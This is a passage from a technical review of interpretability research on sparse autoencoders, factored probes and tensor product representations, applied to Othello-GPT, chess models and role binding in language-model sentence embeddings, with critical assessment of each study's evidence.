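The result is even weaker evidence about whether an SAE has latents for rules, because step length combines changes in all 8,192 latents and can rise or fall without any latent that represents a rule. A simpler explanation is that the detector measures how much of the board changes. Every legal move flips at least one disc, while a move that traps nothing flips none, so the step after it might be shorter even if the model only tracks the board. The detector worked best on moves that trap nothing, with an AUROC of about 0.76 on raw activations, against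 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Testing whether the model represents the rule would require changing the activations and observing the effect, which Cao and colleagues leave for later work.

### What latents stand for at each layer

Coverage compares latents with facts chosen in advance. Zhang started from the latents instead, fitting decision trees at all six layers of the 6 × 6 Othello model to predict when each latent is on. Zhang first tried TopK SAEs but dropped them because simple positions activated as many latents as complicated ones, which made the latents harder to interpret. In the JumpReLU dictionaries Zhang trained to replace MLPs, a simple position activated about 15 latents and a complicated one about 40.

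The table shows the results for SAEs on the residual stream, with layers counted from 1.

| Layer | L0 | Latents examined | Tree F1 above 0.99 | Tree F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 617 | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 714 | 28% | 61% |
| 3 | 37.4 | 663 | 21% | 64% |
| 4 | 24.0 | 351 | 15% | 64% |
| 5 | 22.9 | 460 | 10% | 59% |
| 6 | 256.1 | 4,108 | 7% | 43% |

The share of latents that a tree describes almost perfectly falls with each layer, but the share scoring above 0.90 rises until the middle layers and drops sharply only at the last. This shows that fewer latents match a rule exactly as depth increases, which is a weaker finding than Zhang's conclusion that latents become harder to interpret.

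Many of the exact matches in early layers also reflect the list of moves more than the board. A typical matching feature is active until a particular square appears in the list. It therefore indicates that the square is empty, which is easy to detect and is the kind of fact that Huben's SAEs found most often.

Zhang fitted the trees to samples balanced between positions where the latent was on and positions where it was off. If the validation samples were balanced too, the F1 scores overstate how well the trees predict rare latents. Suppose a latent is on in 1 per cent of all positions, and its tree correctly predicts 99 per cent of these but also wrongly predicts that the latent is on in 1 per cent of the rest. The tree's F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample but only 0.66 across all positions.

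Zhang's interventions give more direct evidence about how the dictionary represents a square. In one game, Zhang switched off ten fifth-layer latents whose rules involved an opponent's disc on a certain square. The total probability of four moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20 to 34 per cent. Switching off an unrelated latent left it at 20 per cent. In the dictionary that replaces the same layer's MLP, switching off nine latents for another square raised the probability of one such move from 0.02 to 7.4 per cent, and switching off only three raised it to 5.6 per cent.

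So several latents contribute to the model's treatment of one disc, as one would expect if many of them represent that disc together with something else. But all of Zhang's interventions come from a single game, so they don't show how common this is. The low L0 at this layer may be part of the reason for this pattern. An average of 22.9 active latents is too few for one per square on a 36-square board. A game averages about 20 discs on the board, so there would be just enough for one per disc, with almost none left for other information.

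### Building sparsity into the model

An SAE is a separate network trained after the model it interprets, and its reconstruction of that model's activations always loses something. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried instead to train a chess model whose own neurons are easier to interpret. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One can treat the experts together as one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off.

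MoE-X is a mixture-of-experts model that uses two of its eight experts at a time. It replaces the usual GELU activation function, which rarely outputs exactly zero, with ReLU. This reduces the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. MoE-X also changes the router to favor the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this from the mean and variance of each expert's weights, without running every expert.

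Yang and colleagues scored the neurons with the chess measures from Karvonen and colleagues. The models in the table use the same number of parameters for each token. Switch is a standard mixture-of-experts design.

| Model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary transformer, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

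MoE-X predicts moves about as well as the ordinary transformer, with a validation loss of 0.211 compared with 0.213. Nearly all of its gain over Switch comes from ReLU, since Switch with ReLU and its usual router already reaches a board reconstruction score of 0.829. But ReLU lowered both scores in the ordinary transformer, so sparsity seems to help only when the layer is wide enough.

Sparser experts made the board much easier to read from many neurons together, but coverage barely changed, rising from 0.424 to 0.428. The gap between the two measures therefore appears in a model's own neurons as well as in SAEs, even though reading neurons directly involves no reconstruction loss. This suggests that at least part of the gap comes from how chess models represent positions or from how the two scores work.

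Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X scores better than an ordinary transformer with an SAE of 4,096 latents at the same total number of parameters. Its advantage over SAEs in general is less clear, because the best chess SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction, slightly above the MoE-X scores in the table, though on a different model. MoE-X makes the neurons inside an MLP easier to interpret, while those SAEs describe the residual stream, which carries information about the board from one layer to the next. MoE-X also requires training a new model, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one.

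## Squares and colours as separate factors in Othello-GPT

Coverage and board reconstruction both treat an Othello board as a list of separate facts, so neither gives a dictionary a higher score for recording that "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" share a colour. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions for these facts in Othello-GPT can be built from a smaller set of vectors, one for each square and one for each possible content. They trained a probe that uses 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, and it read the board with 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe of the same kind was just as accurate on boards encoded with random vectors, which by design have no common factors, so the accuracy doesn't show that the model represents squares and colours separately. The arrangement of the square vectors is somewhat better evidence that it does.

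### Roles, fillers and binding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, defined the scheme that Lee and colleagues used, the tensor product representation (TPR). He began the work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks could not represent structured objects adequately. In a TPR, a structure has roles, such as the squares of a board, and each role has a filler, such as a disc. Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the role vector by each number in the filler vector, which gives a table of products. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

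B = Σ_s r_s ⊗ f_y(s)

Here r_s is the vector for square s, y(s) is the content of that square, f_y(s) is the vector for that content, and ⊗ stands for the multiplication.

As an example, take two squares with the role vectors C4 = (1, 0) and C5 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Let the filler vectors be mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, −1) and empty = (−1, 0), so that the first number tells whether the square is occupied and the second tells who holds it. If C4 is mine and C5 is empty, the tables are as follows, with a semicolon between rows:

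C4 ⊗ mine = [1, 1; 0, 0]

C5 ⊗ empty = [−0.6, 0; −0.8, 0]

B = [0.4, 1; −0.8, 0]

Swapping the two contents gives a different table, [−0.4, 0.6; 0.8, 0.8], so B records which content belongs to which square. The sum of the vectors for C4, C5, mine and empty would be the same in both cases.

Unbinding recovers the content of a square from B. For C4, one needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with C4 and 0 with C5, and (1, −0.75) is such a vector. Multiplying the rows of B by these two numbers and adding them gives

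1 × (0.4, 1) − 0.75 × (−0.8, 0) = (1, 1)

which is the vector for "mine". For C5 the unbinding vector is (0, 1.25), and the result is (−1, 0), or "empty". Smolensky proved that this method is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

A simpler method uses the role vector itself for unbinding. For C4 this gives (0.4, 1), which is "mine" plus 0.6 times "empty". Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. When the role vectors have length 1, its weight is the cosine between the two roles. Despite an intrusion, the correct filler can still be the one that fits best. The dot products of (0.4, 1) with the three fillers are 1.4 for "mine", −0.6 for "yours" and −0.4 for "empty", so "mine" fits best by a wide margin. For C5 the same method gives 0.2, −1 and 0.4, so "empty" fits best by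 a small margin.

### What a list of directions leaves out

Writing each table's four numbers in a row gives the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) for "C4 is mine" and (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8) for "C5 is mine". The TPR shows that both directions have the same filler vector, which a list of directions does not. Two role vectors and three filler vectors generate all six directions in the example, and 64 role vectors and three filler vectors would generate all 192 on a full board. On every square, changing a disc from yours to mine adds the square's role vector multiplied by the difference between the two filler vectors.

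A linear probe cannot show whether Othello-GPT represents squares and colours as separate factors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which applies roles and fillers to language models, derives a linear probe from a tensor product representation (TPR) by algebra alone. The success of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes on Othello-GPT is therefore to be expected whether the model uses a TPR or 192 unrelated directions.

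The latents of a part code resemble what Smolensky calls a purely local representation, which has one unit for every possible filler in every possible role. Smolensky lists its drawbacks in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Most of the units are idle at any time (128 of the 192 for an Othello board). The number of roles has a fixed limit. Similar elements get unrelated units, so the network cannot use their similarity to generalise.

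In 1989, Thorpe drew a related distinction between local codes, in which each concept has its own dimension, and distributed codes, in which a concept spreads over several dimensions that also serve other concepts. An informal 2023 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses Thorpe's coloured shapes to argue that "distributed" covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, a red square is made of a part for red and a part for square. The note argues that the two are in tension, although one representation can use both.

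A TPR of the Othello board always has composition, at least in principle, but it needs superposition only if there are fewer role dimensions than squares. With 64 role dimensions, each square can have its own dimension and the code is local, whereas with 52 the square vectors have to overlap. Smolensky also points out that, with a few qualifications, local and distributed versions of a TPR behave the same way in a network that computes only weighted sums. They can behave differently in a network with nonlinear units, such as Othello-GPT, so the difference could affect what the model computes even though a linear probe hardly detects it.

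### The factored probe

Lee and colleagues' probe works in two steps. A linear map M turns the 512 activations h into a table B with 52 rows and 2 columns. The probe then scores each content c of each square s as

score(s, c) = r_s · B · f_c, with B = M(h)

and picks the content with the highest score. Training on labelled boards sets M, the 64 square vectors and the three content vectors together.

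At layer 7, 52 role dimensions and 2 filler dimensions were enough to match the 99 per cent accuracy of ordinary linear probes. One filler dimension was not enough. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the square vectors alone don't account for the accuracy, but it also follows from the formula. With a single filler dimension, each of the three contents is represented by one number, and all three are multiplied by the same number from B. The largest product always comes from the highest or lowest of the three, so the probe can never predict the middle one.

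The factored probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, 42 per cent fewer than the 192 × 512 = 98,304 in the linear probes. This comparison overstates the reduction, because a square's three contents differ along only two independent directions, so a linear probe needs only 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The factored probe has 14 per cent fewer parameters than that. Nearly all of its parameters are in M, which has no factored structure.

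Cao and colleagues refitted both kinds of probe on layer 5 of the same model, using 1.16 million positions and the same training procedure for each. The factored probe had an accuracy of 0.9920 and the linear probe 0.9937, so the result replicates, though the factored probe makes about a quarter more errors. They also tested the factored probe on 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, comparing each move with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. The probe's "mine" score minus its "yours" score for the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, so the probe does register flips.

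Lee and colleagues also built a row-column version, which replaces the 64 square vectors with 8 row vectors and 8 column vectors. B becomes a three-dimensional table, and the score for a square multiplies it by the vectors for the row, the column and the content. The main row-column version has 8 dimensions for rows, 8 for columns and 2 for contents. This gives it 65,670 parameters, almost exactly as many as the reduced linear probe needs. An appendix to their paper explains that this version must be able to match the linear probes because the 8 row vectors can all be perpendicular, and so can the 8 column vectors, which gives every square its own pair of numbers in the table. The trained row and column vectors were close to perpendicular. This version's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model represents rows and columns.

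### Recovering the linear directions

Multiplying out the formula for the score shows that the factored probe is linear in the activations. Each pair of square and content therefore has one effective direction, r_s ⊗ f_c mapped back through M. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of linear probes they had trained separately. The two sets matched almost perfectly with 64 role dimensions, and their cosine similarities were still high with 56.

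They conclude that the linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation. But the match between the two probes is weak evidence for that, because both learned to predict the same labels from the same activations. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that the residual stream has only one linear copy of each square's contents. If so, any accurate linear readout should end up close to the same directions, whether or not it is built from factors.

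The interventions don't favour the factored description over the list either. Lee and colleagues repeated the earlier board-editing test on 1,000 positions, each time changing the content of an occupied square. With the factored probe, they replaced the product r_s ⊗ f_old with r_s ⊗ f_new and mapped the difference back into the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors in the predicted moves was near zero, even when they changed several squares at once, but the ordinary linear directions also brought the errors close to zero. Lee and colleagues also tried ten strengths for each change on every test position, so the error counts probably reflect the best strength for each position and would be higher with one fixed strength.

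### Controls for compression and geometry

Lee and colleagues tested whether the 192 linear directions lie in a small subspace, in which case any compression method would work and the factors would be unnecessary. They used a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the best approximation to a matrix from a given number of directions. An SVD with about as many parameters as the factored probe keeps 80 directions, and it was 85 per cent accurate. It needed 120 directions and about 50 per cent more parameters to reach 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues infer that the factored probe captures more than a low-rank approximation.

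The comparison favours the factored probe in two ways. Its table has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so it can read 104 independent directions from the activations, while the SVD of equal size has only 80. Lee and colleagues also trained the factored probe with its constraints in place, but truncated the linear probes after training and did not retrain them. A truncated SVD keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals, but not necessarily the predictions. A linear probe trained with 104 directions from the start would be a fairer control and might well score much higher than 85 per cent.

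The controls for geometry are more informative. For each square's vector, Lee and colleagues found the closest vectors for other squares, taking as many as the square has neighbours on the board (3 for a corner, 8 for an interior square). About 60 per cent of these belonged to neighbouring squares, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. Most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

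They then tested how well the distance between two squares predicts the cosine between their vectors. They grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by the number of rows and columns between them, and predicted each pair's cosine from its group's average. R² is the share of the variance in the cosines that these averages explain. For comparison, they trained two more probes of the same type. One used random boards, with the content of each square chosen independently. The other used real Othello boards but replaced the model's activations with a random coding, in which each combination of square and content has its own random vector and a board is the sum of its 64 vectors.

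| Source of the square vectors | R² |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, random coding | 0.24 |
| Random boards | 0.03 |

The 0.03 for random boards amounts to no structure, since the averages of the 63 groups would explain about 3 per cent of the variance in 2,016 random numbers. The probe's architecture therefore doesn't create a board-like arrangement by itself. The statistics of real games account for part of the arrangement, presumably because nearby squares often have related contents and a compressed probe can make use of that. The difference between 0.24 and 0.54 has to come from Othello-GPT's activations.

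### How strong is the inference?

The random coding undermines the argument from accuracy, because its vectors have no factors in common, yet the factored probe read those boards with 99 per cent accuracy too. A rough calculation suggests why the probe succeeds. If 64 unit vectors are spread evenly in 52 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is only about 0.06. Unbinding a square with its own vector therefore also picks up each of the other 63 squares, with about that weight. If these errors have random signs, they add up to about 0.48, compared with 1 for the correct content. So the probe can usually recover the correct content, even though the square vectors are no longer linearly independent and exact unbinding is impossible.

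Reducing 64 role dimensions to 52 is too mild a test to reveal factors in the model. Using all 64 would test nothing, because the probe is then only a reparameterisation of the linear probes, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative test would keep lowering the number of role dimensions and compare where accuracy drops for Othello-GPT with where it drops for the random coding.

The factors are also not unique, because you can stretch or rotate the content vectors and adjust M to compensate without changing any score. When Cao and colleagues retrained the probe with different random seeds, the angle between content vectors changed from 131.3° to 104.5° with no change in accuracy. They therefore compared the scores rather than the vectors' coordinates. Lee and colleagues plotted the contents with one axis separating empty from occupied and the other separating mine from yours,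 but many other plots would be equally accurate.

The square vectors have the same freedom, so the cosines behind the 60 per cent and the 0.54 also depend partly on which solution training reached. The control probes are a reasonable check because they have this freedom too. But even a stable arrangement would show only that the model's directions for nearby squares are related, which could be true without any separate representation of colour. For example, neurons that shift several neighbouring squares at once, like those Lin and colleagues found, could make the directions for those squares overlap.

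Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours, and they did not study how the factors relate to the model's mechanisms. They note that researchers have to know in advance which structure to look for. The probe's labels already specified 64 squares with the same three possible contents each, so training could not discover that structure.

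They suggest more broadly that linear directions in other models may also belong to larger structures. In one of their examples, a transformer trained on multiplication and studied by Bai and colleagues, each digit has its own direction, but the ten digits together form a pentagonal prism that separates even from odd digits and groups them by their remainder after division by 5. Other work on transformers trained on hidden-state processes reports factored representations of several variables. These cases make a factored board more plausible, but they are not evidence about Othello-GPT.

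Leaving some facts out of the probe's training would test the factors more directly. One could fit a factored probe without any examples of F3 being empty, and work out F3's square vector from its "mine" and "yours" directions alone. Combining that vector with the shared vector for "empty" should predict the missing direction. One could not predict it from a list of unrelated directions, or from a probe with a separate dimension for every square. If the prediction were accurate in Othello-GPT but failed for the random coding, the factors would explain something that the list cannot.

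### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

Suppose the factorisation is real, meaning that the model stores the board as a sum of products of square and content vectors, and that later layers use these shared vectors. An ideal part code would still have 192 latents, because each product adds one direction to the residual stream. No single latent could stand for C4 or for "mine", because a latent has only one direction. With 52 role dimensions and 2 filler dimensions, the products that involve C4 lie in a plane, and those that involve "mine" can span up to 52 dimensions. An SAE could therefore find every part of the board and still omit the relations between them.

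Those relations might still be visible in the latents' directions. If the map from the table to the residual stream preserved angles, the cosine between two latents' directions would equal the cosine between their square vectors multiplied by the cosine between their content vectors. With any other linear map, researchers would have to fit the factors to the directions, as Lee and colleagues did with the activations. Both methods require first sorting the latents by square and content, which takes labels and a dictionary that has a latent for most facts. The Othello dictionaries tested so far don't have that coverage.

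Overlap between square vectors would also change the incentive to merge parts. In the example, the directions for "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" have a cosine of 0.6, so a merged latent has an activation of 1.79, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular. An L1 penalty would therefore favour merging neighbours of the same colour less strongly. But with a tight limit on the number of active latents, one latent could represent either direction with less error than if the two were perpendicular.

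Lee and colleagues ask whether some SAE latents correspond to interactions between components, and if so, how to interpret them. *Relational Composition* (2024), an earlier survey by Wattenberg and Viégas, raises a related problem. A model may bind things with arbitrary ID vectors, which point to information without containing it, like reference numbers. An SAE might then find latents that have no meaning in terms of the input, and a researcher who keeps only the meaningful latents would discard the relations. Researchers can also build the product form into an SAE, as some have done for sentences.

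If the factorisation is only a convenient description, an SAE with a perfect part code would miss nothing that the model uses. The colour shared by "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" would be a fact about Othello that the analyst adds. Smolensky similarly notes that one construction in his theory is done "by the analyst, not necessarily by the network". The neurons Lin and colleagues describe give this reading some support, because each implements a rule for particular squares and none applies a general colour rule to the whole board. This evidence is not decisive, because a model could store the board in factored form and still update it with local rules.

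Both readings include the same effective direction for each combination of square and content, so the low coverage scores are a shortcoming of the SAEs either way.

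## Who did what to whom: sentences in language models

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words but describe different events. An SAE with one latent per word would represent both sentences the same way. To distinguish them, an SAE needs latents that record who is the subject and who is the object, just as latents for a board need to record which disc is on which square. For short sentences with a fixed pattern, latents such as "the subject is the actor" can record this. SAEs trained without labels appear to find such latents at least in part, but their published scores barely depend on whether a latent distinguishes subjects from objects. In longer texts, a language model often spreads a relation over several tokens, so an SAE applied to one token at a time may not capture it.

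### How a network could combine features

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider what an SAE would find if a network combined features in a way that preserves their order. Their example is a picture of a duck and a capybara. Adding the vectors for the two animals gives the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. A network could avoid this by multiplying each vector by a matrix that depends on its place in the relation:

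r = Ax + By

If A and B differ, exchanging x and y generally changes r. If the matrices are random, the direction for a duck on top is nearly perpendicular to the direction for a duck underneath, and an SAE trained on r should find both. A network with m features would then have 2m directions for the SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. In a sentence, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would be echoes, and they would appear in the dictionary as unrelated entries.

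Echoes could also mislead people who use latents to steer a model. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to each token's activation, so that t_i becomes t_i + At_(i−1). If v is the direction for toxic text, the new activation can contain v because of the current token and Av because of the previous one. Both directions may predict toxic text well, but the model's next token may depend mainly on v, in which case subtracting Av would change little.

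A network could instead multiply the two vectors, as in a tensor product. If each vector can contain any of m features, there are m² possible products, or a million for m = 1,000. Many would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to get a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call representations that dictionary learning misses "dark matter". They also note that Bricken and colleagues' SAE has no latent for English prepositions in general, but has separate latents for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry. We would expect latents like these if the network multiplied features, but they are weak evidence that it does, because a sparsity penalty can favour such combinations even when the network only adds features.

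Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and they cite mixed evidence on products in real networks. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had largely negative results, but some recurrent networks showed signs of tensor structure.

### Dictionaries for 29,645 sentences

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang Enyan and Thomas McCoy use sentences simple enough that one can count the possible dictionaries. Each has the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". The subject and object each come from a list of 77 occupations, and there are 5 verbs, which makes 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences.

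A dictionary with one latent per sentence would need 29,645 latents, with one on at a time. A part code needs 159 latents (77 for subjects, 5 for verbs and 77 for objects), with three on at a time. Each stands for a word in a particular role, such as "actor" as subject. A tensor product representation needs only 85 vectors, 82 for the words and 3 for the roles, because "actor" has the same vector as subject and as object. A dictionary with 82 latents for the words alone would be about half the size of the part code, but the same latents would be on for a sentence and for its reversal, in which the subject and object are swapped.

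Zhang and McCoy studied three embedding models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B), which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, and three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), which predict the next token. For the language models, they used the last layer's activation at the full stop, which comes after the whole sentence.

Linear probes confirm that activations in ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B encode which person is the subject and which is the object. The probes identified the correct subject in over 99 per cent of test sentences and the correct object in over 96 per cent. If the activations recorded only which two people were in the sentence, the probes would be right about half the time.

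Zhang and McCoy then approximated the activation h with a tensor product:

h ≈ W(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

Training adjusts the word vectors f, the role vectors r, the matrix W and the offset b together. On new sentences, the encoder explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance for the embedding models and 64 to 74 per cent for the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because their full-stop activations were not trained to represent sentences.

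A good fit is weaker evidence of shared word vectors than the formula makes it seem. The 82 word vectors have 128 or 256 dimensions, so they can all be linearly independent, as can the three role vectors, which have four dimensions. W can then send each of the 159 pairs to any vector, as if the pairs had nothing in common. The same was true of the row-column probe for Othello. The fit therefore supports only the claim that the activation is roughly a sum of three vectors, one for each word in its role.

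Other evidence supports this additive structure. If the activation is such a sum, replacing one subject with another should shift it by the same vector whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, the shifts for the same replacement in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

### Building an SAE from the fitted encoder

The fitted encoder is enough to build latents for the pairs without training an SAE. For example, to compute the latent for "the subject is the actor", one first subtracts b from the activation and multiplies the result by an approximate inverse of W, which gives an estimate of the table of products. Multiplying this estimated table by the unbinding vector for the subject role gives an estimate of the subject's word vector. The latent's score is the dot product of that estimate with the vector for "actor", and it should be high when the actor is the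 subject.

These steps are all weighted sums, so they combine into a single row of encoder weights and a bias. ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. Repeating this for all 159 pairs gives the encoder of an SAE, and the decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder's weight matrix (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one).

Zhang and McCoy compared these constructed SAEs with two kinds of trained SAE. TopK SAEs learned without labels. Supervised SAEs had one latent for each of the 159 pairs, and their loss included a term that rewarded high scores for the three correct latents.

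To measure feature quality, they assigned each latent of a TopK SAE to the pair it detected best on the training sentences, then calculated its AUROC for that pair on the test sentences. Huben used the same measure for Othello. The table gives the average AUROC over each dictionary's latents, and its last two columns compare the variance explained by the constructed SAE and by the fitted encoder.

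| Model | TopK SAE: latents, K | Quality, TopK | Quality, supervised | Quality, constructed | Variance explained, constructed SAE | Variance explained, fitted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 1,024, 8 | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% | 93% | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1,024, 8 | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% | 97% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1,024, 32 | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% | 92% | 90% |
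| Qwen3-8B | 4,096, 64 | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% | 99% | 71% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2,048, 128 | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,024, 128 | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% | 98% | 74% |

Both kinds of trained SAE explained between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAEs therefore reconstruct the activations about as well as the others, but their latents match the pairs less closely. This is partly expected, because the supervised and constructed SAEs received the list of pairs in advance. Their high quality mainly shows that a linear readout can detect the pairs, which the probes had already shown.

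### What the quality score misses

The score is a poor test of whether a latent distinguishes roles. Take a latent that is equally active whenever "actor" appears, whether as subject or object. As a detector of "the subject is the actor", it is always on when it should be. Among the sentences with a different subject, it is on only when the actor is the object, which happens in 1 sentence out of 77. Those sentences produce ties, which count as half, so the latent's quality is

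76/77 + ½ × 1/77 ≈ 0.994

A dictionary of such latents would score about 99.4 per cent and still give "the actor will see the chef" and its reversal the same description. Every TopK SAE in the table scores below this. Their latents may well distinguish roles (Zhang and McCoy mention finding ones such as "subject, doctor"), but the averages don't show it. Calculating the AUROC using only sentences in which the actor appears would be more informative.

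Averaging over latents also hides how many pairs have a good detector. A dictionary could score 100 per cent even if all its latents detected only a few occupations. Conversely, ModernBERT's TopK SAE could have a perfect latent for each of the 159 pairs and still average only 72.5 per cent, if its other 865 latents averaged 67 per cent. Coverage, which takes the best latent for each property, would distinguish these cases.

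The higher scores for the language models may come partly from how Zhang and McCoy selected the SAEs. For the language models, they kept the SAE with the best feature quality on validation data, while for the embedding models they chose based on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

Merging is unlikely to be the main problem here, because a TopK SAE has no reason to merge words once K is at least 3, and the smallest K in the table is 8. If it did merge them, a latent for "the actor sees" would be on in only a fifth of the sentences with the actor as subject, so its quality would be about 60 per cent. Having too many latents on is more likely to be a problem. Between 8 and 128 are on for three words, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too high an L0 also produces mixed latents. None of these dictionaries can have a latent for each sentence, because they have at most 4,096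 latents and reconstruct sentences that were not in the training data.

For OLMo-2-13B, the constructed SAE explains 98 per cent of the variance, but the encoder it is built from explains only 64 per cent. The encoder adds the same vector for "actor, subject" in every sentence, whereas the SAE's latents can vary in strength, and any number of them can be active at once. Two unrelated word vectors have a positive dot product about half the time, so many latents for absent words could be weakly active. Together, the latents can reproduce variation that three fixed vectors cannot. If training found nearly the best fit, 64 per cent is closer to what a strict part code can explain in this model, and the other 34 points must come from differences in strength or from additional latents.

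### Words in new roles

Zhang and McCoy used held-out pairs of nouns and roles to test whether the subject and object roles share word vectors, which the ordinary fit cannot show. They removed every sentence that had any of seven nouns, such as "professor" and "artist", as its subject or any of seven other nouns as its object. They then trained new encoders for the three embedding models and tested them on the 5,145 removed sentences. To predict the vector for "professor, subject", an encoder had to combine what it had learned about "professor" as an object with what it had learned about other subjects.

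The encoders explained 95 per cent of the variance in the removed sentences on average, compared with 97 per cent in other test sentences. (The paper does not explain why the 97 per cent is better than the main fits on the same models, which used more data.) In most of the removed sentences, only one of the three words was in a new role. Even so, if each word contributed a third of the variance and the encoder could explain none of the new word's share, the figure would be around 65 per cent. A noun's contribution as subject can evidently be predicted from its contribution as object.

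This is stronger evidence for shared factors than there is for the Othello board, where nobody has reported such a test. But it doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on the role. If most of a noun's contribution is the same in either role, copying it from one role to the other would be enough to give a high score. One could isolate the part that depends on the role by comparing the predicted difference between a sentence and its reversal with the actual difference.

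Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Both tasks depend on order, so a code that ignored position would fail. They held out one number at each position and measured whether the network still produced the correct output when the encoder's approximation replaced the network's internal state. It did so 94 per cent of the time on average, with results ranging from 100 per cent for the simplest type of network to 82 per cent for one of the others.

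Neither test involves an SAE, and papers disagree on whether SAEs can handle new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) states in its subtitle that linear probes and SAEs fail at compositional generalisation. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) reports success on the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, but with concepts defined in advance. The standard SAE objective does not reward learning that "professor" as subject and "professor" as object share a word, but an SAE trained with labels can learn this.

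### Changing the subject

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the language models use the structure that the encoder describes. They gave a model a prompt such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "linguist", and a second prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist". They then used activation patching, which replaces the activation at one layer and token in one prompt with the activation from the other, and measures how much the answer changes.

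Zhang and McCoy compared this with patching in a calculated activation. They took one prompt's activation and added the change that an encoder fitted to that layer predicts when "linguist" replaces "actor" as the subject. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models and differed by at most 0.0014 on average.

The agreement is remarkable, though much of it probably comes from positions where neither patch has an effect. Patching has an effect mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones. The encoder's prediction therefore seems to capture what the model uses when one noun replaces another. But this test doesn't require the model to represent roles either. The second sentence already names the student, so the model could answer correctly by choosing the other person in the first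 sentence. A patch that swapped the subject and object would be a better test.

Ordinary text also has far more than three roles. In "the chef whom the actor saw called the doctor", the chef is the subject of "called" and the object of "saw". A part code with one latent for each word in each role would need a million latents to cover 50,000 words and 20 roles, and many of those pairs rarely occur. Zhang and McCoy say that a code with one entry for every combination of word and syntactic position would be "hopelessly large". SAEs with millions of latents exist, but rare pairs would still have too few training examples, as Wattenberg and Viégas predict for products in general.

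### Relations between tokens

A sentence embedding, or the activation at a full stop, has to represent a whole sentence in one vector, but a language model can also keep related words in separate tokens and mark them as belonging together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts about where people live, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one vector, called a binding ID, to the activations for Alice and France, and a different one to those for Bob and Thailand. In their account, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with the matching binding ID.

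Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the marks. To swap the countries' marks, they estimated the average difference between the activations for countries in the two positions, then added it to the activation for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. In LLaMA-30b, an older model, accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's marks had the same effect. When they swapped both, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

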